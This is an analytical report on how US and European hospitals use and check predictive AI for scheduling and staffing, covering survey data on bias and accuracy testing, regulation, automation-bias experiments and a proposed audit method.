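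In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records, up from 66% in 2023. Among these hospitals, the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. That means about a third of all hospitals used predictive AI for scheduling in 2023, and nearly half did in 2024.

The wording limits what these numbers mean. The option on the form was "Facilitate scheduling (e.g., predicting no-shows or block utilization)", where block utilisation means how fully surgeons use their reserved operating time. A hospital would tick this box whether it used predictions to double-book patients or only to adjust operating schedules. ONC also describes predictive AI as software that classifies or scores individuals, and the question gives risk scores and clinical decision support as examples, so a hospital whose only model forecasts daily admissions might reasonably have answered no.

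Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that in 2025, 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 53% of all hospitals used AI for scheduling. The response rate was 55%. The fall from 71% in 2024 to 69% is not good evidence of a decline, because the two figures were calculated differently. The 2025 figure includes tools outside the electronic record and counts hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, while the 2024 figure excludes those tools and those hospitals. They do not report how many hospitals checked their models.

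### Why one survey produced both 44% and 73%

In the survey, hospitals also reported what share of their models had been evaluated with their own data, choosing from all, most, some, few, none or don't know. The table gives ONC's results for hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Type of check | 2023: at least a few models | 2023: all or most | 2024: at least a few models | 2024: all or most | 2024: don't know |
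|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after introduction | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% | 18% |

A separate analysis of the 2023 survey, by Paige Nong and colleagues in Health Affairs, gave more worrying figures. The University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* reports that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and only 44% for bias. The 44% matches ONC's figure for hospitals that checked all or most of their models. A hospital that checked three of its ten models would count towards the 73% but not the 44%.

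Nong later co-wrote *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which describes the earlier result as hospitals "consistently" doing such evaluations. That wording supports this explanation. But some accounts omit the qualifier. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025) reported that 56% of hospitals did not report evaluating for bias, although about half of those had checked at least a few models. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, likewise presents the 2024 figures for "all or most" models as the share of hospitals that carried out assessments.

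Both headlines are correct, but they report different measures. The 73% is the share of hospitals that had at least begun to look for bias. The 44% is more informative for a patient affected by one particular model, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone checked that model.

The share of hospitals checking at least one model for bias hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, while the share checking all or most of their models rose by 13 percentage points. This suggests that hospitals already checking some models began checking more of them, though the data for the two years did not cover exactly the same hospitals.

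In 2024, 82% of hospitals said they had checked at least a few models for accuracy and 15% didn't know, which leaves about 3% that had checked none. The same subtraction leaves about 5% for bias. Far more hospitals were unsure than said they had checked nothing, even though the questionnaire went to the person who knew most about the systems. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year.

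Everson and colleagues also counted hospitals whose models ran outside the electronic health record, as many allocation dashboards do. In this larger group, 66% of hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy in 2024, and 53% had done so for bias. Almost a third did none of the three kinds of check for most of their models.

### Which hospitals check

ONC's 2024 figures show large differences between hospitals. The last two columns cover only hospitals that used predictive AI and appear to count those that checked all or most models.

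| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI | Checked accuracy | Checked bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a larger system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 72% | 55% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% |

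Belonging to a larger system made the biggest difference to how much local testing hospitals did, probably because one central team can test a model for many hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals with higher profit margins also did more local testing in 2023. So did hospitals that built their own models, which takes skills similar to those needed for testing.

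Independent hospitals are less likely than hospitals in larger systems to check their AI models for bias, but they are also less likely to use AI. If 37% of independent hospitals use AI and 69% of those haven't checked most of their models for bias, then about 26% of all independent hospitals use AI without having checked most of their models. The same calculation gives 33% for hospitals in larger systems. Small hospitals are worth helping, but a regulator who looked only at them would miss most of the hospitals with unchecked models.

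The for-profit figures are somewhat suspect because these hospitals reported checking for accuracy and bias at identical rates in both years (85% and then 83%), while every other group checked for bias less often than for accuracy. The identical rates could reflect thorough testing, or a few large chains giving one answer for all their hospitals.

### What a reported check can miss

A hospital can answer the survey honestly and still have a poor check. The survey's example of a bias test is whether false positives are equally common across groups. Such a test could have missed the racial gap in the cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited if it had compared the algorithm's scores with its own target, cost. The survey has no question about what hospitals compare their scores with.

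A hospital may also have too few records to measure a model's error rate for each ethnic group. If a no-show model wrongly flags 30% of the patients who attend, a hospital needs records for about 320 patients who attended from one ethnic group to measure that group's rate to within five percentage points (with 95% confidence). With 30 patients, the margin is 16 points either way. A small rural hospital could therefore run the recommended test, find no significant difference and learn almost nothing. It would do better to pool its records with those of similar hospitals.

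Hospitals may also not test the tools that matter most for allocation. In the 2023 survey, hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to report local testing than those that used them for outpatient follow-up or billing. Fierce Healthcare quotes the researchers as suggesting that hospitals may wrongly see administrative uses as lower risk. If so, a hospital that has checked "most" of its models may have tested its sepsis alert but not the model that lists patients for follow-up calls.

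In 2024, 74% of hospitals said more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Sharing responsibility brings in more expertise, but each group can assume that another has done the evaluation.

The American Hospital Association (2026) questionnaire covers "monitoring of accuracy, bias or impact" in a single line, so the answers will not distinguish a hospital that measures whether patients wait less from one that only compares forecasts with admissions. A new question about how much information hospitals have on each tool's development and testing should be more useful. The questionnaire has no question about whether staff can override a prediction. Searches up to December 2026 found no published results from the questionnaire.

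### Whether nurses can overrule a score

The most direct evidence from staff comes from National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, which surveyed more than 2,300 members in early 2024. Half said their employer used software to estimate how ill patients were and how many hours of nursing they would need. Of those nurses, 69% said their own assessments didn't match the software's.

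Such a gap affects staffing directly. If the software allows five hours of nursing a day for each of 24 patients and they need six, the ward is 24 nursing hours short each day, or three eight-hour shifts. But the survey didn't measure how large or frequent the mismatches were, or whether the nurse or the software was right.

Some hospitals also used scores to predict complications or to judge whether patients were on schedule for discharge. At those hospitals, 40% of nurses said they couldn't change a score to reflect their own judgement. The union was campaigning for a pause on hospital AI and reported no response rate, so members with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

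A score that nurses can't edit isn't necessarily a bad design. If a nurse overwrites a prediction of 20% with 60%, the hospital loses the evidence it needs to test the software later. The hospital would do better to keep the original score and record her disagreement next to it, provided that staffing or discharge decisions can follow her judgement. The union's question doesn't separate hospitals that let decisions follow a nurse's judgement from hospitals that require nurses to follow the score.

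In Incredible Health's *2026 State of Nursing Report*, only 8% of nurses said that frontline staff were always involved in choosing AI tools, and nearly half had received no training. The company found that nurses who helped choose a tool tended to trust and use it more, which is an improvement only if the tool is reliable.

*Nurses feel left out of AI adoption* (Becker's ASC Review, 2026) describes a survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,575 clinicians in 118 countries. In it, 41% of nurses said decisions about AI rarely or never reflected their views, but only 19% of physicians thought this was true of nurses, so physicians who run AI projects may not realise that nurses feel ignored. None of these surveys asked bed managers whether they were free to go against a forecast.

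### Which rules cover which tools

The table compares three tools. The first ranks patients in an emergency department, the second predicts missed appointments, and the third forecasts admissions for a whole site.

| Rule | Emergency triage | No-show score | Site forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| US rule on patient care decision support tools | Yes | Probably not, if only for scheduling | Probably not |
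| US medical device law | Often | No | No |
| US transparency rule for record software | If the record supplier provides it | If the record supplier provides it | Possibly, if the record supplier provides it |
| US state laws on coverage decisions | No | No | No |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Only without meaningful human involvement | Only if the effect is significant and no person is meaningfully involved | No |
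| England's clinical safety standards | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| British equality duty on public bodies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

There are good reasons to concentrate on decisions about individual patients. A patient denied care because of software can contest that decision and has someone to appeal to, whereas nobody can easily show that a demand forecast caused a patient's wait. Strict duties for every spreadsheet that predicts demand would also cost hospitals a lot for little benefit.

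But a forecast can do more harm than a triage score. On a day with 200 arrivals, a triage tool that wrongly delays one patient in 200 affects one person, while a forecast that leaves the department two nurses short can slow care for all 200.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

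European hospitals don't yet have to comply with these duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved the compliance date for the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

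The duties generally won't apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A public hospital could therefore use an existing triage tool for more than three years without these safeguards.

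Annex III includes emergency patient triage and public authorities' assessments of who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. The last column of the table matches each European Commission example of what it considers high-risk with the hospital tool it most resembles. These matches are inferences, not the Commission's own comparisons.

| Commission's example | High-risk | Similar hospital tool |
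|---|---|---|
| Ranking patients in an emergency department | Yes | Triage list |
| Sharing out limited hours of home care | Yes | Ranked list for scarce follow-up care |
| Finding people who need preventive care, without affecting who gets it | No | List on which everyone gets a call |
| Predicting a wildfire and recommending where to send staff | Yes | Dashboard that recommends which site gets a spare team |
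| General forecasts of floods, fires and other disasters | No | Forecast of admissions |

The distinction between the two forecasting examples is narrow. A screen that shows 60 expected admissions at one hospital and 52 at another resembles the flood forecast. If the software also recommended sending the spare nurses to the first hospital, it would look more like the wildfire tool. The comparison is imperfect because the wildfire tool's category concerns emergency first response, not moving nurses between hospitals. But a busy manager may send the nurses to the same hospital whichever screen she sees.

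This could give suppliers a reason to remove even useful recommendations from their dashboards. LeClerc's road-salting results support showing the threshold for action next to a probability, but a supplier may worry that this makes the tool high-risk.

A supplier can't avoid the duties just because a person makes the final decision. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding. The Commission planned to adopt final versions by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

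A triage tool may also be a medical device, as Eglovitch explains in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026). If it assesses patients clinically and needs an outside assessor's approval, the later date for products applies. If it only puts patients in order, the earlier date applies, so the duties may take effect eight months sooner.

The Digital Omnibus also extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick. This does not help when a tool's records omit ethnicity, unless the hospital can link them to other data.

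### US federal rules

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule adopted in 2024 applies this ban to automated and non-automated tools that support clinical decisions ("patient care decision support tools"). Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of these tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that each of those tools leads to discrimination.

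Under the health department's explanation of the rule, these duties don't cover patient scheduling or staffing when they are unrelated to clinical decisions about patient care. The duties therefore probably don't apply to a forecast of admissions or to a no-show score that a clinic uses only for booking. The general ban on discrimination still applies, so a clinic whose double-booking makes Black patients wait longer could face a complaint, even though it has no specific duty to look for the problem beforehand.

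The focus on inputs is another weakness. A search for tools that use race would have missed the algorithm in Obermeyer's audit, which did not use race. A hospital might still have found it through another listed input, such as age, but would then have had to think of testing it for racial differences.

Medical device law excludes allocation tools more clearly. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed software for a health facility's administrative support from the definition of a device. Its examples include handling appointment schedules and admissions, and predicting future use of services from past claims. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore doesn't review typical bed-forecasting software before a hospital buys it.

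The Act also excludes some clinical decision support, but only if it meets several conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that people are more prone to automation bias when they have to act quickly. In a January 2026 revision, it relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate. The administrative exclusion doesn't require independent review, although a manager with ten minutes before a bed meeting also has to act quickly.

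A 2024 federal transparency rule requires suppliers of certified electronic record software to let users see 31 pieces of information about each predictive model they supply, such as its intended use, its training data and how the developer tested it for fairness. The rule defines a predictive model by how the software works, and the model's purpose doesn't have to be clinical, so a no-show score could qualify, and a demand forecast within the record system might too.

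The rule's main limit is that it applies to software developers, so a hospital that builds its own forecast or buys a separate dashboard may not get this information. The exception is large, since half of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had models they had developed themselves and 52% had models from third parties. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the requirement, to reduce the burden on developers. Hospitals would then have to ask for the same information in their contracts.

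### State laws on coverage decisions

Several states restrict how insurers use AI to decide whether to pay for care. California's law, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use such software but requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. The software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and can't rely only on data about groups. Texas goes further and bans automated systems from making such denials, even in part.

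These laws concern insurers' decisions about individual patients, so they don't apply to a hospital's staffing forecasts. Federal law also overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, the kind that use nH Predict. Medicare's administrators told these plans in February 2024 that they can use software to predict a patient's length of stay, but can't end coverage based on that prediction alone.

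These laws don't require hospitals to follow the same principle, but it would be useful there too. If a prediction alone isn't enough reason for an insurer to stop paying for a nursing home, it is hard to see why it should be enough for a hospital to move a patient to one.

### British rules

British data protection law restricts the use of software to make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote these rules, and the new version has applied since February 2026. People affected can ask for human intervention and contest the result, and the rules are stricter for health data.

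The NHS emergency forecasting tool falls outside the rules on automated decisions because it makes no decision about an identifiable patient. A list of people for discharge or follow-up care comes closer to being covered, but most hospitals have a person approve it. Whether that approval counts as "meaningful" involvement depends on what the person does. A discharge coordinator who approves 80 names in four minutes spends three seconds on each, which is too little time to consider anything except the score.

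England's clinical safety standards deal with harm more directly. DCB0129 applies to makers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. Both groups must keep a hazard log, assess the risks and have a qualified clinician oversee the work. The standards apply whether or not the software makes decisions alone, so they can cover a screen that misleads staff.

Under NHS guidance, however, their scope depends on whether a system supports patients' direct care in real time or close to it. OPTICA, which tracks individual patients awaiting discharge, clearly comes closer to this than a forecast of admissions two weeks ahead. A trust could still choose to apply the method to a forecast. One hazard would be a forecast that is too low during a flu outbreak, and a possible control would be to call local care homes before cancelling agency staff.

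The equality duty is the broadest of these rules. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies in Great Britain must consider how their work affects people with protected characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. The duty applies to planning as well as to decisions about individuals. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex.

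An NHS trust that uses forecast attendance to divide staff between clinics has the same duty. It must consider people who are missing from the attendance figures because of barriers such as a lack of interpreters, but the duty doesn't prescribe a test or require a particular division of staff.

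## Tests of human review, interface changes and audit

Most rules on hospital AI assume that a person can catch the software's mistakes. Researchers have tried to help people catch more of them by adding warnings, asking people to decide before they see the software's advice, and explaining how the software reached its answer. Most of these tests concern diagnosis, and the largest concerns hiring and lending. None involved beds or rotas, so they are only indirect evidence about allocation dashboards. An audit, a planned check of a tool's errors and effects, can find mistakes that reviewers miss, but the case for its steps is based mainly on reasoning and expert advice.

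### A traffic light for doubtful advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, training alone did not protect physicians from planted errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a nudge, a cue that steers people without restricting their choices, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Some physicians, chosen at random, also saw the nudge.

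The nudge had two parts. A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below it, each recommendation had a numeric rating and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average set the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that level but under 100%, and green if all three ratings were 100%.

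Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising for a change that is so easy to make, although the true benefit could be small.

The score averages all six cases, so it doesn't show how the nudge's effect differed between right and wrong advice. If the nudge changed nothing in the three cases with right advice, it raised scores by about 15 points in the three with errors. But a gain of 20 points with wrong advice and a loss of 5 with right advice would produce almost the same average. Scores could fall with right advice if an orange light made physicians doubt it. A hospital would want both figures before copying the nudge, and would also want to know which part worked. The same physicians saw the reminder and the lights, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

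A coloured light takes seconds to read, but each recommendation requires running three models. The lights may also have been unusually reliable in this trial because the models were used to detect errors that people had planted. Different models often make the same mistakes. In the first week of an epidemic, three admission forecasts based on the same hospital records could all be far too low, yet the light would be green because they agreed.

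Displaying an AI's uncertainty can cause under-reliance. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, a randomised trial with a mock checking task, pharmacists whose AI displayed its uncertainty were more likely to reject correctly filled medication that the AI had advised them to accept than pharmacists whose AI displayed none. They also rejected correctly filled medication more often than pharmacists working alone. In a pharmacy, that mistake leads to a second check. A bed manager who dismisses a correct surge warning because an orange light marks it as uncertain could leave a ward short of nurses.

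### Deciding before seeing the advice

A dashboard could hide its forecast until the manager has typed in her own estimate. Psychologists call this kind of interruption cognitive forcing. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, advice based partly on interviews about AI in the NHS, recommends it for clinicians. A clinician who sees the software's answer first may never form her own opinion, but if she has already written one down, she notices when the software's answer differs. The same advice warns that people who get a prediction late may reject it too readily.

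Tests of forcing measures have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that in one-off decisions, forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. It also cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce bias in that experiment, particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking.

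AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography experiment in which it also made little difference whether radiologists saw the AI's rating before or after recording their own. Six radiologists each read 200 examinations, and the researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Radiologists who saw a shifted rating first followed it in 36.1% of cases, and those who recorded their own rating first changed to the shifted one in 33.9%.

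The first of these figures can include mistakes that the radiologists would have made anyway, while the second counts only cases in which they gave up a right answer. On the examinations with unaltered advice, their unaided answers were right 86% of the time. If they did equally well on the others, they abandoned about 39% of their right answers when they saw the wrong rating, even though they had already written them down.

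Deciding first can also lead people to make less use of good advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after they worked through each case. The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

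Everett's trial included no planted errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually wise. When the advice is good, a trial will tend to favour whichever order makes people follow it more. The result is still a fair warning for hospitals with accurate forecasts.

Deciding first added a modest 57 seconds per case on average, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure. Only the second difference was statistically significant. At 92 seconds each, a manager who made six estimates a day would spend about nine extra minutes on them. That is manageable when planning next week's rota but perhaps not during a crisis. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency care, cites an experiment in which people under time pressure decided faster, and with similar accuracy, when they saw the advice first.

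Everett and colleagues also found that physicians' answers could influence the AI's output. Physicians in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the system, which then had to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that adds a language model to its dashboard should therefore obtain the model's estimate before giving it the manager's.

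Another option is to show advice only on request. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports an experiment in which people followed advice more often when they had asked for it, whether or not it was right. When they didn't ask, they did better on cases the AI got wrong and worse on those it got right. Overall, people who could request advice did no better than people who always saw it.

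For routine bed planning, having staff write down their own estimate before they see the forecast is probably worth the minute or two it takes, mainly because the hospital can then measure how the forecast changes decisions. There is only weak evidence that this prevents errors.

### Explanations

An explanation can help people catch a mistake if it makes the advice easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. A manager can't easily verify a breakdown showing that cold weather added four admissions to Thursday's forecast. A list of the discharges that a bed forecast assumes would be more useful, since each ward sister could check her own patients in a minute.

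*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats by giving 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, either without AI or with a diagnosis from GPT-4. Ranges in the last two columns of the table show how the rate varied depending on whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong.

| Format | Advice right | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
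|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, but there is little evidence that it helped radiologists resist errors. As the last column shows, they followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. They followed it much more often with the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete, so radiologists stop considering others. These rates rest on few cases, because the step-by-step advice was wrong in only four of the 20.

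Part of the benefit came from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate. In cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. The advantage remained significant in a separate analysis that adjusted for the accuracy of the advice. The reasoning was about 190 words, compared with about 60 for the plain answer, which adds roughly half a minute of reading per case.

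Cited sources can make both right and wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

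When the AI was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they didn't. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI's answer and in 2 of 25 where they didn't. The experiment doesn't prove that the sources caused these changes, because physicians whom the AI had already persuaded may have been more likely to think its sources supported it.

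Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, worked better in the mammography experiment. With them, the rates at which radiologists followed wrong ratings fell to about 17% or 18%, half the earlier level. But the heatmaps came in the last of three rounds with the same images, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A heatmap also points to a spot that the radiologist can examine, and an admissions forecast has no equivalent.

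### Human overseers

People who review software's decisions can miss discrimination even after a warning. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a European Commission experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one candidate from each of 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen candidate performed well. One group worked without AI. A second group had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

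The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals still gave it as much weight as the other groups gave the fair AI. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. With the generic AI, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but did not reduce nationality bias.

Even when the software clearly preferred one candidate, the overseers chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following it. So they relied on the AI too little and still passed on its discrimination. A small influence is enough, because a shift from 50% to 55% across 1,000 choices between equally suitable people gives the favoured group 50 extra places, although no single choice looks wrong.

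In follow-up interviews, professionals said they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, along with regular monitoring and feedback to decision-makers about their own possible biases. The experiment did not test whether these measures work. A hospital could, for instance, require a manager whose own estimate exceeds the forecast by ten patients to ring the wards before sending staff home.

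Oversight has worked better where reviewers do the whole task themselves. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found. Final accuracy was lower with an AI first reader than with a human one (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

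Such review also takes time. The same paper describes a trial in which replacing one of the two radiologists with AI halved the number of independent readings but increased disagreements needing a further decision by 38%. In another evaluation, human readings fell by 41% and further decisions rose by 11%. Both arrangements probably saved work overall, but a hospital that counts only the readings would overstate the reduction in work.

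### Patients the reviewer never sees

Suppose software ranks 1,000 patients after discharge and flags 100 of them for a nurse to review. Forty of the flagged patients need a call, and so do 18 (2%) of the other 900. A nurse who makes no errors keeps those 40 and removes the other 60 flagged patients. She still misses the 18 because she never sees their records, and the log of her reviews would not include those misses.

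Neither better explanations nor deciding first can help her find those 18 patients. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. They argue that it grows as people come to trust a tool, and that incident reports will attribute the resulting omissions to human error without mentioning the software. Nobody has yet tested the concept, though Health Education England's interviewees raised the same worry about absent flags.

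A radiologist who reads every X-ray could record her own finding before learning that the AI found nothing, so Karraz and Shahin go too far when they argue that deciding first can never help in such cases. But a team that opens only the flagged records can't judge the unflagged ones first, and many hospital lists work that way.

Physicians may not learn from experience that an AI's labels are unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients, half of whom an AI had labelled highly sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians saw each result immediately but generally kept trusting the labels. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians didn't notice.

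A useless label can seem to work. If a physician gives the drug to 24 of the 30 patients labeled "sensitive" and 15 of the 30 others, she should expect about 18 recoveries in the first group and 13 or 14 in the second. The first group does better only because she treated more of its members.

### What an acceptance rate can show

Hospitals can easily count how often staff accept a tool's recommendations, and a figure of 95% may look like proof of automation bias. Whether it is depends on how often the tool was right. If A is the share of recommendations that staff accept and R is the share that are right, then

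share that are wrong and accepted ≥ A − R.

If staff accept 95% of recommendations (A) and 70% of recommendations are correct (R), they accept at least 25 of the 30 wrong ones in every 100. That is strong evidence of over-reliance if they had the information to do better. If R is instead 97%, the formula gives no evidence of a problem, because staff might have rejected all three wrong recommendations and two correct ones.

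*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians saw predictions of whether patients would need to go into hospital and agreed with them 86% of the time on average. They also tended to agree when the prediction was wrong, which by that definition is evidence of over-reliance that the 86% alone could not provide. The wrong predictions seemed to concern harder cases, so the clinicians might have made some of the same mistakes without seeing the predictions.

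Two better measures require people to answer before they see the advice: how often they switch to right advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they keep a right first answer against wrong advice. Chanda's physicians did each about 64% of the time. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists kept their right answers 86% of the time but switched to right advice only 10% of the time, so telling them to be more sceptical would make things worse.

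In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) likewise found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and gained nothing from them on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as if it were unrelated to their own information. A manager would make the same mistake by counting a growing ambulance queue and a high forecast based on the same arrivals as two separate warnings.

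Asking staff how much they trust a tool cannot replace these measures. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them.

### An audit, step by step

For tools such as risk alerts, *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, recommends local testing, human review, audit trails, monitoring of patient subgroups and a way to report errors. The table adapts this advice to allocation dashboards and adds steps that follow from the problems above. None of the studies described here tested whether such an audit improves staffing or patient access.

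| Step | What it can reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test the tool silently on local data | Whether its predictions fit this hospital | Expert advice on local testing; reasoning for hiding the results |
| Compare forecasts with outcomes by site and patient group | Errors that cancel out in an average | Expert advice |
| Check a random sample of low-ranked patients | Omission errors | Reasoning and probability theory |
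| Log overrides with reasons | Whether staff improve on the tool | Expert advice |
| Compare with sites that don't use the tool | Whether patients benefit | Reasoning; trials can show whether a particular tool works |
| Decide in advance who can suspend the tool, and when | Whether the hospital can respond to a failure | Reasoning |

In a silent test, the software makes predictions for several months while staff plan without seeing them. Since nobody acts on the predictions, they can't influence the admissions used to judge them. The test should include a winter. If the tool is good, patients go without its benefit during the test, so a hospital with strong evidence from similar sites could reasonably shorten it.

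The hospital then compares each forecast with what happened. A trust-wide average can hide large errors. If the forecast is six patients too high at one site every day and six too low at another, the total is correct but both sites have the wrong number of nurses. For ranked lists, the auditors can check whether patients from different groups with the same score were equally ill, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

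Next, clinicians check a random sample of the patients whom the tool ranked low. Suppose it ranked 10,000 patients low and wrongly passed over 2% of them, or 200 people. Each random check then has a 98% chance of finding nothing wrong, so

chance that n checks find nothing = 0.98ⁿ.

If the error rate is 2%, a hospital that checks 100 records has about a 13% chance of finding no error and wrongly concluding that its list is safe. With 300 checks, that chance falls to about 0.2%. Finding no errors in 100 checks rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3%, while finding none in 300 rules out rates above about 1%.

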